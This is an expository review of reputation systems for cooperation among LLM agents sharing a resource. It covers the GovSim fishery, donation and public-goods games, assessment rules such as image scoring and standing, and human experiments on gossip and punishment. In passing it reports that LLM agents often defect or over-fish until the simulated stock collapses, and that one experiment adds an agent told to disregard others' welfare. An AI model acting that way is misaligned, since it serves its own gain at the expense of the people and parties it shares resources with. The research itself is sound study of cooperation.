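# Reputation systems and cooperation among language-model agents that share a resource

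## Shared resources, language-model agents and the parts of a reputation system

A reputation system is a way to observe and judge conduct, record and spread the judgements, and let others act on them. Seller ratings on a shopping site are one example, and village gossip is a less formal one. Researchers have recently begun to build such systems for agents that run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, which takes in text and writes a reply. LLM agents increasingly have to deal with one another, in commerce for example, and they often defect when each could gain at the others' expense. In simulated fisheries, they often fish until the stock collapses. Whether a record of past conduct can keep self-interested agents from defecting is an open question.

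Most experiments on reputation among LLM agents address that question indirectly. They use games between pairs of players or games in which players pay into a common fund, and neither kind has a stock that can run out. How far their results apply to a fishery depends on how these games differ from one.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave their agents a version with these payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row):

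| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way (in game theory, it "strictly dominates" cooperation), so two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. From highest to lowest, they must be the payoff for defecting alone (the "temptation", 5), for mutual cooperation (the "reward", 3), for mutual defection (1) and for cooperating alone (0). Ren and colleagues add the usual condition that twice the reward must exceed the sum of the temptation and the lone cooperator's payoff, here 6 against 5. Without it, two players could do better by taking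 turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

The donation game breaks the dilemma into single acts, in each of which a donor may give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Two players who each decide once whether to donate to the other are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each starts with one point, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, a player ends with 2 points when both donate, 1 when neither does, 3 when only the other donates, and 0 when only that player donates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs in place of 3, 1, 5 and 0.

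In a public-goods game, several players decide whether to pay into a common fund, which grows and is then divided equally among all of them, contributors or not. Tewolde and colleagues use a three-player version, with payoffs as if each player began with one unit and every unit in the fund returned half a unit to each player. Each player ends with 1.5 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If two contribute, they end with 1 each and the free rider with 2. If only one contributes, that player ends with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by half a unit, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by half a unit.

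A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on. It is hard to exclude anyone from it, and each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are the standard examples. Selfish users of a common pool take too much of something that already exists, whereas selfish players in a public-goods game fail to contribute to something that doesn't exist yet.

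Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, argued that public-goods and common-pool problems differ fundamentally in rivalry, the degree to which one person's use takes away from another's. They criticized the common habit of treating the two as the same problem. They had people play a public-goods game and a common-pool game with the same best joint outcome but different Nash equilibria (a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone). In both games, behaviour started fairly close to the joint optimum and then moved quickly to that game's equilibrium. If people respond to the difference, a result about contributing to a public good may not hold for harvesting a shared resource.

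### A lake with five users

Work on LLM agents also blurs the distinction between a commons and a public good. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known simulated commons, GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), and describes its scenarios as a type of public-goods game. The description partly fits, since a fish left in the water is a sort of contribution to next month's catch. But GovSim's stock carries over from month to month, which creates problems that do not arise when a fund starts afresh each round.

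In its fishery, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months. Researchers still use the simulation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports runs with teams of three and five agents.

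Five agents who take 10 tons each remove 50, leave 50, and find 100 again the next month, so they can continue indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, the group removes 60, and the remaining 40 tons double to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must then leave 50 tons in the water, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each.

| Tons caught | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Total if nobody over-fishes |
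|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-fisher | 20 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Each other agent | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Group | 60 | 30 | 90 | 100 |

The over-fisher is 6 tons ahead, everyone else is 4 tons behind, and the group as a whole has lost 10.

That outcome assumes that the others help restore the lake. They might instead hold it at 80 tons, which allows a total catch of 40, or 8 each. Over a full year the over-fisher then gets 108 tons and the other four get 98 each. The over-fisher would have got 120 by keeping to 10 a month, so over-fishing was a mistake even in selfish terms. Or everybody might go back to 10 tons a month. The lake then drops from 80 to 60 and then to 20, and in the fourth month the five agents want 50 tons from a lake that holds 20. Whether an agent gains from over-fishing therefore depends on what the others do next, which a reputation system could influence.

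The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines herdsmen on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it, so it makes sense for each to keep adding animals. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Similarly, on the lake, the extra 10 tons reduce the next month's catch by 20 tons, of which the over-fisher loses only 4.

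The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described people who can neither talk to one another nor change the rules, and that real users of a commons often can do both. In the field cases she and her colleagues collected, 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. The arrangements that lasted tended to include monitoring, by the users themselves or by people answerable to them, and penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders. Many groups failed, and Hardin's pessimistic prediction held up rather well where people did not know one another and could not communicate.

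### What an LLM agent is, and in what sense it is selfish

An LLM agent, sometimes called a generative agent, is a program in which a large language model, given instructions and a memory, chooses actions. A month on the lake runs roughly like this. The program assembles a text containing the rules, the agent's role, the size of the stock and notes on earlier months, and the model writes a reply. The program finds the number of tons in the reply, subtracts it and the other agents' catches from the stock, and adds the result to the agent's notes. The model does not change from month to month, so whatever the agent has learned about the others has to be in those notes.

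In most GovSim runs, every agent uses the same model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the standard setup as five agents, each running its own instance of one LLM. The agents have different names and experiences, but they are likely to be far more alike than five fishermen would be, so they may cooperate or fail to cooperate for reasons that have little to do with reputation.

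In this research, "self-interested" refers only to what the experimenters wrote in an agent's instructions, and there are two common ways of writing it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an objective, such as maximising its own long-term payoff. Ren and colleagues give their agents a character instead. They describe each agent in one half of their group of twenty as a "rational and self-interested individual" who often maximises personal gain even at others' expense, and the other half as altruistic and cooperative.

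Giving agents a long-term objective and giving them a selfish character test different things. An agent with a long-term objective should cooperate whenever a good reputation is worth more than the immediate gain from defecting, and nothing in its instructions prevents this. An agent with a selfish character is playing a role, and cooperating may be out of character even when it would benefit the agent. It is therefore in one respect more surprising if selfish agents start to cooperate. However, Zhu and colleagues object that altruists in the population make cooperation easier to start, and that a proper test needs agents that are all self-interested.

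Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions for GovSim's standard agents to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Only in a separate experiment did they add a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and disregard the welfare of others. When the standard agents empty the lake, the cause may therefore be poor foresight rather than selfishness. A record of past conduct would do little for an agent that cannot work out how catching 60 tons of fish affects next month's stock.

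### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The simplest reason for a selfish agent to cooperate is that it will meet the same partner again. Direct reciprocity is helping someone because they helped you. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It needs no reputation system, since each player remembers its own dealings.

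Direct reciprocity stops working when partners keep changing. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because they helped others. For example, A helps B, C hears of it, and C later helps A. To isolate indirect reciprocity, Zhu and colleagues run a donation game in which no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. A selfish donor then has a reason to give only if the agents it will meet later learn of the gift, which they can do through a reputation system.

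### The five parts of a reputation system

Ren and colleagues define a reputation system as one that collects, aggregates and disseminates information about conduct. This definition leaves out who judges the conduct and what happens to an agent with a bad reputation, and actual systems differ considerably on both. A fuller description has five parts: who observes, who judges, what form the record takes, how it spreads, and what consequences it has.

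In GovSim's lake scenario, the agents submit their catches privately, and after the harvest the simulation shows each agent what every other agent took. Observation is the only part of a reputation system that the simulation provides. The agents may talk after the harvest, and any judging or shaming has to happen in that conversation.

An act affects an agent's reputation only when someone judges it good or bad. In ALIGN, the gossip system of Zhu and colleagues, the agent that received a donation or a refusal makes this judgment by writing a message about the donor in one of five graded tones. A system can also apply a fixed assessment rule to everyone. The simplest rule counts helping as good and refusing as bad, while more elaborate rules also take the recipient into account, since refusing to help a known defector may be fair. A fishery needs a different kind of rule because the same catch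 can be restrained or greedy depending on the stock. For example, a catch of ten tons per agent lets a full lake refill but shrinks a lake that holds 80 tons.

The record can be as simple as an image score, which counts only an agent's own helpful and unhelpful acts. RepuNet, the system of Ren and colleagues, keeps a number from −1 to 1 and a sentence in ordinary language (one example calls an agent "too self-centered"). Numbers are easy to compare, but a sentence can include the circumstances, which an observer would need to judge a catch of 10 tons.

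Records spread in two main ways. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the software shows each player the past play of its new partner and of that partner's earlier partners. No agent can distort this record, but somebody has to run the software and see every game. The other way is gossip, a message about a third party's conduct sent to agents who did not see it. Gossip needs no central observer, but the agents who send it can lie.

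In the donation game, later donors refuse to give to an agent with a bad reputation. Other systems allow partner choice, which lets agents decide whom to interact with and so avoid a defector altogether. Both work because each donation or deal involves a particular recipient or partner, whom an agent can refuse. In a fishery, the fish that one agent leaves in the lake are available to all five, including the over-fisher, and the other four can't stop it from fishing by refusing to deal with it. They can scold it or take more fish themselves, but taking more hurts everyone and, on a lake already down to 80 tons, brings the collapse closer. Unless scolding is enough, a reputation system for a common pool probably has to use a penalty from outside the harvest: a fine, a smaller quota, or exclusion from some other activity, such as trade, in which the agents can choose their partners.

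## What game theory shows reputation can do

Game theory can show when a purely selfish agent would maintain a good reputation. Most of the results concern the donation game, in which nothing can run out, so applying them to a shared resource such as a lake requires an extra step.

### Why a selfish agent might donate

Suppose each agent in the donation game alternates between donor and recipient, and faces a different stranger each round. Everyone can see what everyone else has done, and they all follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means they donate until anyone refuses and never donate again after that.

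The agent discounts later payoffs, multiplying the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the payoff of the round after that by δ², and so on. It may discount because it is impatient or because the game may end. If each round is followed by another only with probability δ (the continuation probability), the formulas are the same.

A donor who gives pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* again in the round after that, and so on for ever. The total is

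−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

The right-hand side comes from taking the rounds two at a time. Each pair of rounds is worth δb − c, and each pair counts δ² times as much as the one before. A donor who refuses keeps *c*, but nobody will ever donate again, so its total is 0. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b

An agent that refuses to donate saves *c* today but loses *b* tomorrow. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, an agent that keeps donating can expect 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2 points, against 0 for refusing. At δ = 0.4, it can expect about −0.24, so a selfish agent should refuse. If the benefit were five times the cost, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

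The threat to stop donating after a refusal also has to be credible. It is, because once nobody else is going to donate, an agent gains nothing by donating. No agent gains by deviating at any point in the game, whatever has happened before, and a set of strategies with this property is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In related models, direct reciprocity can sustain donations only if the chance of meeting the same partner again exceeds c/b, and reputation can do so only if the chance of knowing a recipient's record exceeds c/b.

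### What the other agents have to know

Zhu and colleagues proved four propositions about this game before testing LLM agents in it. The propositions differ in their assumptions about how long the game lasts and who learns what a donor did.

If everyone knows which round is the last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to donate in every round, even when all acts are public. In the last round, a donation can earn no later reward, so the donor refuses. Since everyone will refuse in the last round, a donation in the round before earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by deciding at random after each round whether to play another. With a continuation probability of 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, but players never know which round is the last.

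A known final month would have the same effect on the lake. Fish left in the water at the end are worth nothing, so all five agents take what they can. In the month before, a ton left in the water grows to at most two tons, and if the five then split the whole stock equally, the agent that left it gets back only 0.4 tons. If agents who know the final month still cooperate to the end, selfish calculation can't explain it.

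When the game has no known end, the result depends on who sees the donor's act. Zhu and colleagues conclude that everyone refuses if only the donor and the recipient see it. If everyone sees it, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ ≥ c/b. The same threshold applies if only the recipient sees the act but then sends everyone a message about it.

In this game, a selfish recipient has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because it never meets the donor again and its own payoff doesn't depend on what it writes. That indifference is enough to make truthful reporting an equilibrium, but it is a weak basis for a real system, where a small bribe or a grudge against a competitor could lead the recipient to lie.

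Even with gossip, everyone refusing to donate remains an equilibrium. If nobody acts on the messages, a good reputation brings no benefit, so a donor should keep its money. The propositions therefore establish that reputation can support cooperation among selfish agents, but not whether such agents would ever end up cooperating. The same is true of a broader theorem by Tewolde and colleagues, which covers reputation together with three other mechanisms.

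### Cooperation without a shared record

The proposition about private acts appears to conflict with a well-known result in economics. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. Ellison extended the result in 1994, and Pei (2023) explains both arguments in *Lecture 16*.

In one model, the members of a finite group pair off at random in every round to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't know who their partner is and can't see what happens in other pairs. Each member cooperates until it sees a defection, then always defects. If one member cheats, defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the cheat. If the members are patient enough, the eventual loss from cheating outweighs the immediate gain.

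Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their proof assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information. An agent therefore cannot respond to a partner's having cheated it, and contagion never starts. They also assume that no two agents meet twice. This alone would not stop contagion, since A can cheat B, B can cheat C, and C can then meet A for the first time. But an endless game in which no pair repeats needs an endless supply of new agents, whereas Kandori's group is closed, so defection can eventually spread back to the cheat. The proposition holds under its assumptions but is not a general law about private information. In their experiments, the LLM agents remember their own past rounds even without gossip, so the design allows contagion.

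Contagion is still a poor substitute for a record. One defection, even an accidental one, eventually ends cooperation in the whole group. The victim of a first defection also has a reason to keep cooperating, because it believes that at most one other member has started defecting and that it can slow the spread. Kandori's strategy is an equilibrium only if the loss from cooperating with a defector is very large compared with the gain from cheating, and in a large group the required loss becomes implausibly large. Donation-game payoffs make this condition hard to meet, because a player gains *c* by cheating a cooperator and loses the same *c* by cooperating with a defector.

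Ellison solved this problem by adding amnesties. After every round, a random draw that everyone can see decides whether all members forget what has happened and start afresh. Frequent amnesties weaken the penalty for cheating, but if they are too rare, a victim may keep cooperating to stop defection from spreading. The group can choose a rate in between, at which a member who has seen no defection is just willing to cooperate. A member who has seen one then prefers to defect, because one more defector matters less when there are already several. This works for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs if the players are patient enough, and Ellison also found a way to do without the random draw.

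Amnesties work when defections are occasional mistakes. They work less well when some agents always defect, because a member who suspects there are many such agents has little reason to cooperate again after an amnesty. On the lake, an amnesty may also come too late, because a collapsed fish stock does not recover.

Simple contagion also depends on the punisher gaining from defection. A buyer who stops trusting all sellers after one bad purchase may gain nothing, and simple contagion then fails. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) constructed equilibria for such games, but they are far more elaborate. Buyers delay punishment for a long initial phase, until they expect many others to be punishing too.

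Kandori's article also models something closer to a reputation system, in which every agent carries a label and the community updates the labels by a fixed rule. Patient agents can then sustain any outcome that benefits them all, though designing the rule is difficult.

### Which refusals should count

The simplest label is the image score, a tally of an agent's own acts. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) studied it in *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity*, using an evolutionary model where strategies that earn more become more common. Agents that help only those who have helped others can resist defectors. However, agents that help everyone can become more common in such a population by chance, because they earn as much as the discriminating agents as long as nobody defects. Once there are enough of them, a defector can profit from their help without helping anyone.

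A more basic flaw of image scoring is that it ignores the reason for a refusal. If a donor with a clean record refuses a known defector, it saves the 1 point that giving would take, but the refusal goes on its record and later donors will refuse it in turn. With a benefit of 2 and δ = 0.9, the earlier calculation shows that the donor can expect about 4.2 points if it gives and 0 if it refuses. A selfish donor should therefore give to the defector, and if every donor reasons this way, defectors go unpunished.

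Zhu and colleagues' proof for public gossip has the same problem. In their strategy, recipients report only "cooperate" or "defect", and donors never again help anyone with a report of "defect". But a donor that refuses to help a defector gets such a report itself, so it would do better to help. The proposition still holds if the strategy is changed slightly so that agents disregard refusals to known defectors. They can identify these refusals because all the messages are public.

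Under a rule called standing, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, refusing to help is wrong only if the recipient was in good standing. Under a stricter rule called stern judging, helping a recipient in bad standing is also wrong.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
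| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

An assessment rule can also take the donor's own reputation into account. It must then cover eight situations (a good or bad donor, a good or bad recipient, help or refusal), which allows 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An agent must also decide whether to help in each of the four combinations of reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to act. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations and found eight, known as the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation and resist other strategies. These include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring. Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without penalty. They differ mainly in the reputations they assign to agents that help bad recipients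 and in how they rate what bad agents do to each other.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority that watches every act and assigns reputations. The assumption leaves open what happens when agents form their own opinions and sometimes misread what they see.

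One mistaken belief can lead to a series of disagreements about who is good, even when all the agents correctly apply the same rule to what they believe. Suppose A wrongly believes that C is bad and refuses to help C. Everyone else sees A refuse a good recipient and marks A as bad. When B later refuses to help A, most observers approve, but A, who considers itself good, marks B as bad.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated the leading eight under such conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In one set of runs, 30 players followed one of the eight rules, 30 always helped and 30 always refused. Bystanders saw 90 percent of interactions, and observers misread 5 percent of what they saw. After two million interactions, the players who used stern judging were in effect assigning reputations at random. Players who followed another of the rules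 came to consider everyone bad. Followers of four of the eight rules regarded between 31 and 50 percent of the constant defectors as good, because those rules let a bad player earn a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player.

Players could then copy whoever was earning more, and helping gave the recipient a benefit five times the donor's cost. Five of the eight rules sustained no cooperation. The most robust was consistent standing, which expects a good donor to refuse a bad recipient but two bad agents to help each other. It prevailed 89 percent of the time against players who always helped and players who always refused. Even so, cooperation rarely rose above 65 percent, because players took a long time to recover from each disagreement and made new mistakes in the meantime.

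The players in this model never talk to each other, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail when players judge each other privately might work if agents shared and discussed what they saw. That counts in favour of gossip and public records. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) offers a remedy that relies less on communication. It replaces the choice between good and bad with a graded score, so that a single misreading need not ruin a reputation.

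Agents can disagree about each other's conduct even when they all see it accurately. In GovSim, all the agents see the same catches, but two could still disagree about which catches were greedy, and each would then regard the other's reaction as unfair.

### Why the lake is harder

All of these rules depend on an agent being able to help one party and refuse another, but an agent that takes less from the lake can't choose who benefits.

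In the earlier example, the over-fisher gained 10 tons and lost 4 the next month, when the group cut its catch to refill the lake. With a discount factor δ, the net gain is 10 − 4δ, which is positive for any δ from 0 to 1. So if the others always repair the damage, even a perfectly patient agent gains from over-fishing.

The others could instead threaten to stop repairing the damage from over-fishing. In a grim-trigger version, any over-fishing leads all five agents to empty the lake the following month. The over-fisher then gets 20 tons in the first month, 16 tons (a fifth of the remaining 80) in the second, and nothing afterwards. At δ = 0.9 that is worth 34.4 tons, against 100 for taking 10 tons a month forever. The threat would deter over-fishing if the agents were sure to carry it out. But doing so would reduce each innocent agent's total from 100 tons to 24.4, so the other four would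 have a strong reason to negotiate and forgive, and an over-fisher could expect them to. A single misjudged catch would also destroy the fishery permanently.

### Linking the catch to other dealings

A better threat would hurt only the offender and require little sacrifice from the others. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, found one by linking two games. In the first, each member of a group decides once whether to give up *C* towards something that benefits all the others. Although this is a public-goods game rather than a commons, it has the same problem that contributors can't exclude free riders from the benefit. The members then play a helping game, which continues for another period with probability *w*. In each period, a randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give up *c*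 to provide *b*. Everyone knows everyone's history.

The key strategy is the "Shunner". A Shunner contributes to the group project and then helps only members in good standing. A member that didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A member that contributed but later refused to help someone in good standing also loses its good standing, but can regain it by helping.

When Shunners are common, a defector saves *C* and forfeits the helping game. In a large group without errors, contributing is better if

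(b − c) / (1 − w) > C

where 1/(1 − w) is the average number of periods. Panchanathan and Boyd use a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, a *w* of 0.95 and a *C* of 5 in one example. Twenty periods of help, each worth 1 on balance, easily outweigh 5. With their full formula, which allows for groups of 100 and for members who fail to help 5 percent of the time, the left side drops only to about 17.9.

This arrangement also deals with second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but leave punishing defectors to others. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents that skip it do better, punishers die out, and defectors return. A Shunner punishes by not helping, which saves it *c*, so it does better than members who keep helping everyone. This advantage depends on occasional mistakes, because without them nobody would be in bad standing and Shunners would have nobody to refuse.

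Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out agents that contribute to the group project and then refuse to help anyone. He showed that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version of the model once such agents enter. It is less clear that they would thrive in the original model, where an agent loses its good standing the first time it refuses to help a good member. Shunners then stop helping it, so it faces much the same trade-off as a donor who saves *c* and loses *b*.

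Other limits are harder to dismiss. The condition doesn't include the benefit to the group, so the same threat can uphold a useless or harmful norm. On the lake, it could enforce a custom of taking 10 tons each even after the stock has fallen to 80. Universal defection is also stable. If a population already plays the helping game without regard to contributions, a few Shunners can't change it. They refuse to help non-contributors, who treat the refusal as unjustified and shun them in return. Designers of a system of software agents might avoid this last problem by linking help to contributions from the start.

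To apply the idea to the lake, suppose the five agents also do each other favours, such as mending nets, and help only agents in good standing. Let good standing be worth *v* tons of fish a month, and let an over-fisher lose it for ever from the next month on. The loss is then worth δv + δ²v + …, or δv/(1 − δ). Over-fishing once, by 10 tons, does not pay if

10 − 4δ ≤ δv / (1 − δ)

δ must be at least about 0.87 for *v* = 1 and about 0.78 for *v* = 2. If δ is a continuation probability, the fishery must last on average about seven and a half months in the first case and four and a half in the second. Favours worth a tenth of an honest catch can thus deter this offence if the agents expect to keep interacting for long enough.

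A fixed penalty such as loss of standing can deter a small offence and still fail to deter a large one, which gives an agent that is going to offend at all a reason to take far more than its share. An agent that takes 35 tons instead of 10 leaves 25 in the lake, which double to 50, and the whole group must stop fishing for a month to restore the stock. The offender gains 25 tons and loses 10 the month after. With *v* = 2 and δ = 0.8, that is a net gain of 17, which exceeds the 8 it loses in favours. Taking only 10 tons too many brings a net gain of 6.8 and loses the same 8 in favours, so it isn't worthwhile.

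The threat is weaker still if an excluded agent can keep fishing. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, the group project happens once, before the helping starts, so an outcast can't free-ride again, but an outcast on the lake can over-fish whenever the others have refilled it. If it alternates between taking 20 tons one month and 6 the next, it averages 13 a month, 3 more than an honest agent. Good standing worth 1 or 2 tons a month can't deter that, however patient the agent is. It would have to be worth more than 3 tons a month, and about 3.7 at δ = 0.9.

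Letting offenders earn back their standing would give them a reputation to lose again, but it would also weaken the penalty for a first offence. Cutting an outcast's quota or barring it from the lake would be more direct, but it requires the other agents to have some control over the harvest.

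## Experiments with people

According to game theory, selfish agents might protect a shared good if their standing in a helping game depended on it. Researchers in Germany tried this arrangement with students before Panchanathan and Boyd modelled it in 2004.

### A public good linked to a helping game

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck published their experiment in 2002 as "Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'", and Semmann (2003) describes it in full in *Human Cooperative Behavior*. The "commons" in the title was a public-goods game, with no stock for players to deplete.

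The participants were 114 first-year students in 19 groups of six, who sat behind partitions and knew one another only by pseudonyms. In a public-goods round, each could pay DM 2.50 into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the six. Each payment returned only DM 0.83 to the student who made it, a loss of DM 1.67 whatever the others did, but if everyone paid, each gained DM 2.50. In a helping round, or donation game, each student could give up DM 2.50 so that another received DM 4. The same two students never swapped roles, which ruled out direct reciprocity. While a donor decided, a screen showed everyone the recipient's past choices in both games.

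Ten groups alternated between the public-goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public-goods rounds and then eight helping rounds. In those nine groups, contributions to the fund fell over the first eight rounds, as they usually do in such games. In the alternating groups, contributions started high and did not decline significantly, and these groups earned more from the fund.

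Donors in the alternating groups were more likely to refuse students who had just failed to pay into the fund. Skipping a payment saved a student DM 1.67, while missing a gift cost DM 4. A student therefore lost money by skipping if that raised the chance of missing the next gift by more than about 42 percentage points, or by less if it also made later donors more likely to refuse. A donor who refused saved DM 2.50, just as Shunners in Panchanathan and Boyd's model save by refusing.

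After round 16, all the groups played four more public-goods rounds and no helping rounds. The experimenters told about half the groups that only public-goods rounds would follow. Contributions declined in these groups but held up in the others, where students, as far as they knew, might still need help later. The published abstract describes the decline as a quick drop "to zero", which seems exaggerated, since the graph's scale starts at 35 percent. Some students evidently kept paying when they had nothing to gain from a good record.

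One alternative explanation was that switching between two games had overloaded the students' attention. Semmann and his colleagues tested this with 120 students, again in groups of six, and gave each student two pseudonyms. Donors in the helping game could see what a student had done in public-goods rounds under one pseudonym but not under the other. In the test rounds, ten groups used the traceable pseudonym first and the other ten used the untraceable one first.

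| Average share contributing | Traceable name | Untraceable name |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable name first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Untraceable name first | 66.0% | 48.2% |

The students cooperated less as soon as they played under a name that could not be linked to them in the helping game. But more than 40 percent of their choices under that name were still contributions, so reputation accounts for only part of the cooperation. In another experiment, with 228 students, donors gave the same weight to a record from another group as to one from their own.

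### How people judge a refusal

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an early donation game in which eight groups of ten Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give someone else 4. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had on average helped more often in the past than those who got nothing. This result is consistent with both image scoring and the standing rule, two ways donors might judge a recipient's record.

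Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment in 2001 to distinguish image scoring from the standing rule. In each of 23 groups, six students played the donation game with a seventh person whom the experimenters had secretly told to always refuse. Refusing to help this person would count against a student under image scoring but not under the standing rule. The students who refused were later refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also helped other players more often, as if to make up for the refusal.

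In 12 of the groups, the screen also displayed second-order information, which described the people a recipient had earlier helped or refused. Displaying it had no obvious effect, probably because everyone had watched all the earlier rounds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of displaying such information. But students in all 23 groups had seen enough to tell when a refusal was justified, and they mostly didn't excuse justified refusals.

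Milinski suggests that people use image scoring because it works with incomplete information. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know what the refused person had done, whether that person's own refusals were justified, and so on. A tally of good and bad acts is still useful if a few are missing. The review *Helping in humans and other animals*, however, calls the evidence mixed and cites more recent work in which people did take the context of an act into account.

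People also reward generosity that does not benefit their own group. In another of Semmann's experiments, students in a donation game could also give to UNICEF in public. The experimenters told some players to give to UNICEF every time and others never to do so. Those who always gave received DM 12.80 more from the other students than those who never gave. But players got back only about a third of a mark for each mark they gave to UNICEF, so giving lost them money overall.

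### Gossip compared with punishment

In these experiments, the screen showed every act accurately. In *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), participants did the reporting themselves. The researchers recruited 265 Americans online for a public-goods game in groups of four. Each player got 10 points a round and could contribute any number to a fund, which the researchers doubled and divided among the group. The game lasted four rounds, and nobody met the same person twice.

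In some groups, participants could send notes about the other members to those members' next groups. One note read, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk". In other groups, participants could punish someone by giving up one point to take away three of theirs. A third set of groups had both options, and a fourth had neither.

Participants who could gossip contributed an average of 7.44 points a round, compared with 6.38 for those who could not. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The option to punish had no significant overall effect on contributions, though it seemed to raise them slightly in the last two rounds.

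Gossip had a clearer effect on earnings, but mainly where people could also punish. The averages and differences that Wu and colleagues report imply these total earnings over the four rounds:

| Points earned | No gossip | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **No punishment** | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| **Punishment** | 48.5 | 61.8 |

Each person would have earned 40 points if everybody had kept their points, and 80 if everybody had contributed everything. When people could not punish, gossip raised earnings by only 3.4 points, about the size of the standard error for comparisons of this kind, so it may have added nothing. When they could punish, gossip raised earnings by 13.3 points, partly because people who could gossip punished less. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes a German experiment with a similar result, in which people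 with a reputation to protect punished rarely, and mainly punished the worst free riders.

The comparison also favoured gossip by making it free while punishment cost points. Some participants dropped out, and an experimenter played in their place. On the other hand, people who received a bad report about another player could do little with it. They could not exclude the free rider, and contributing less themselves would hurt the whole group, much as catching more fish would hurt everyone who shares a lake. Wu and colleagues point to earlier research in which gossip worked better when people could choose their partners and shut out free riders.

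Afterwards, the participants played a trust game with new partners and no gossip. An investor could send up to 10 points, which were tripled, and the receiver decided how much to return. People who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points and returned 40 percent on average, compared with 6.4 points and 32 percent for the rest. The benefit may not be general. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* reports that people who behave well only to avoid rejection may cooperate less with different partners later.

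### Cutting ties

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) had participants play a cooperation game with the people they were connected to in a network. The participants did not share a resource. Cooperation stayed high when they could change their connections frequently, but not in the other conditions. They tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

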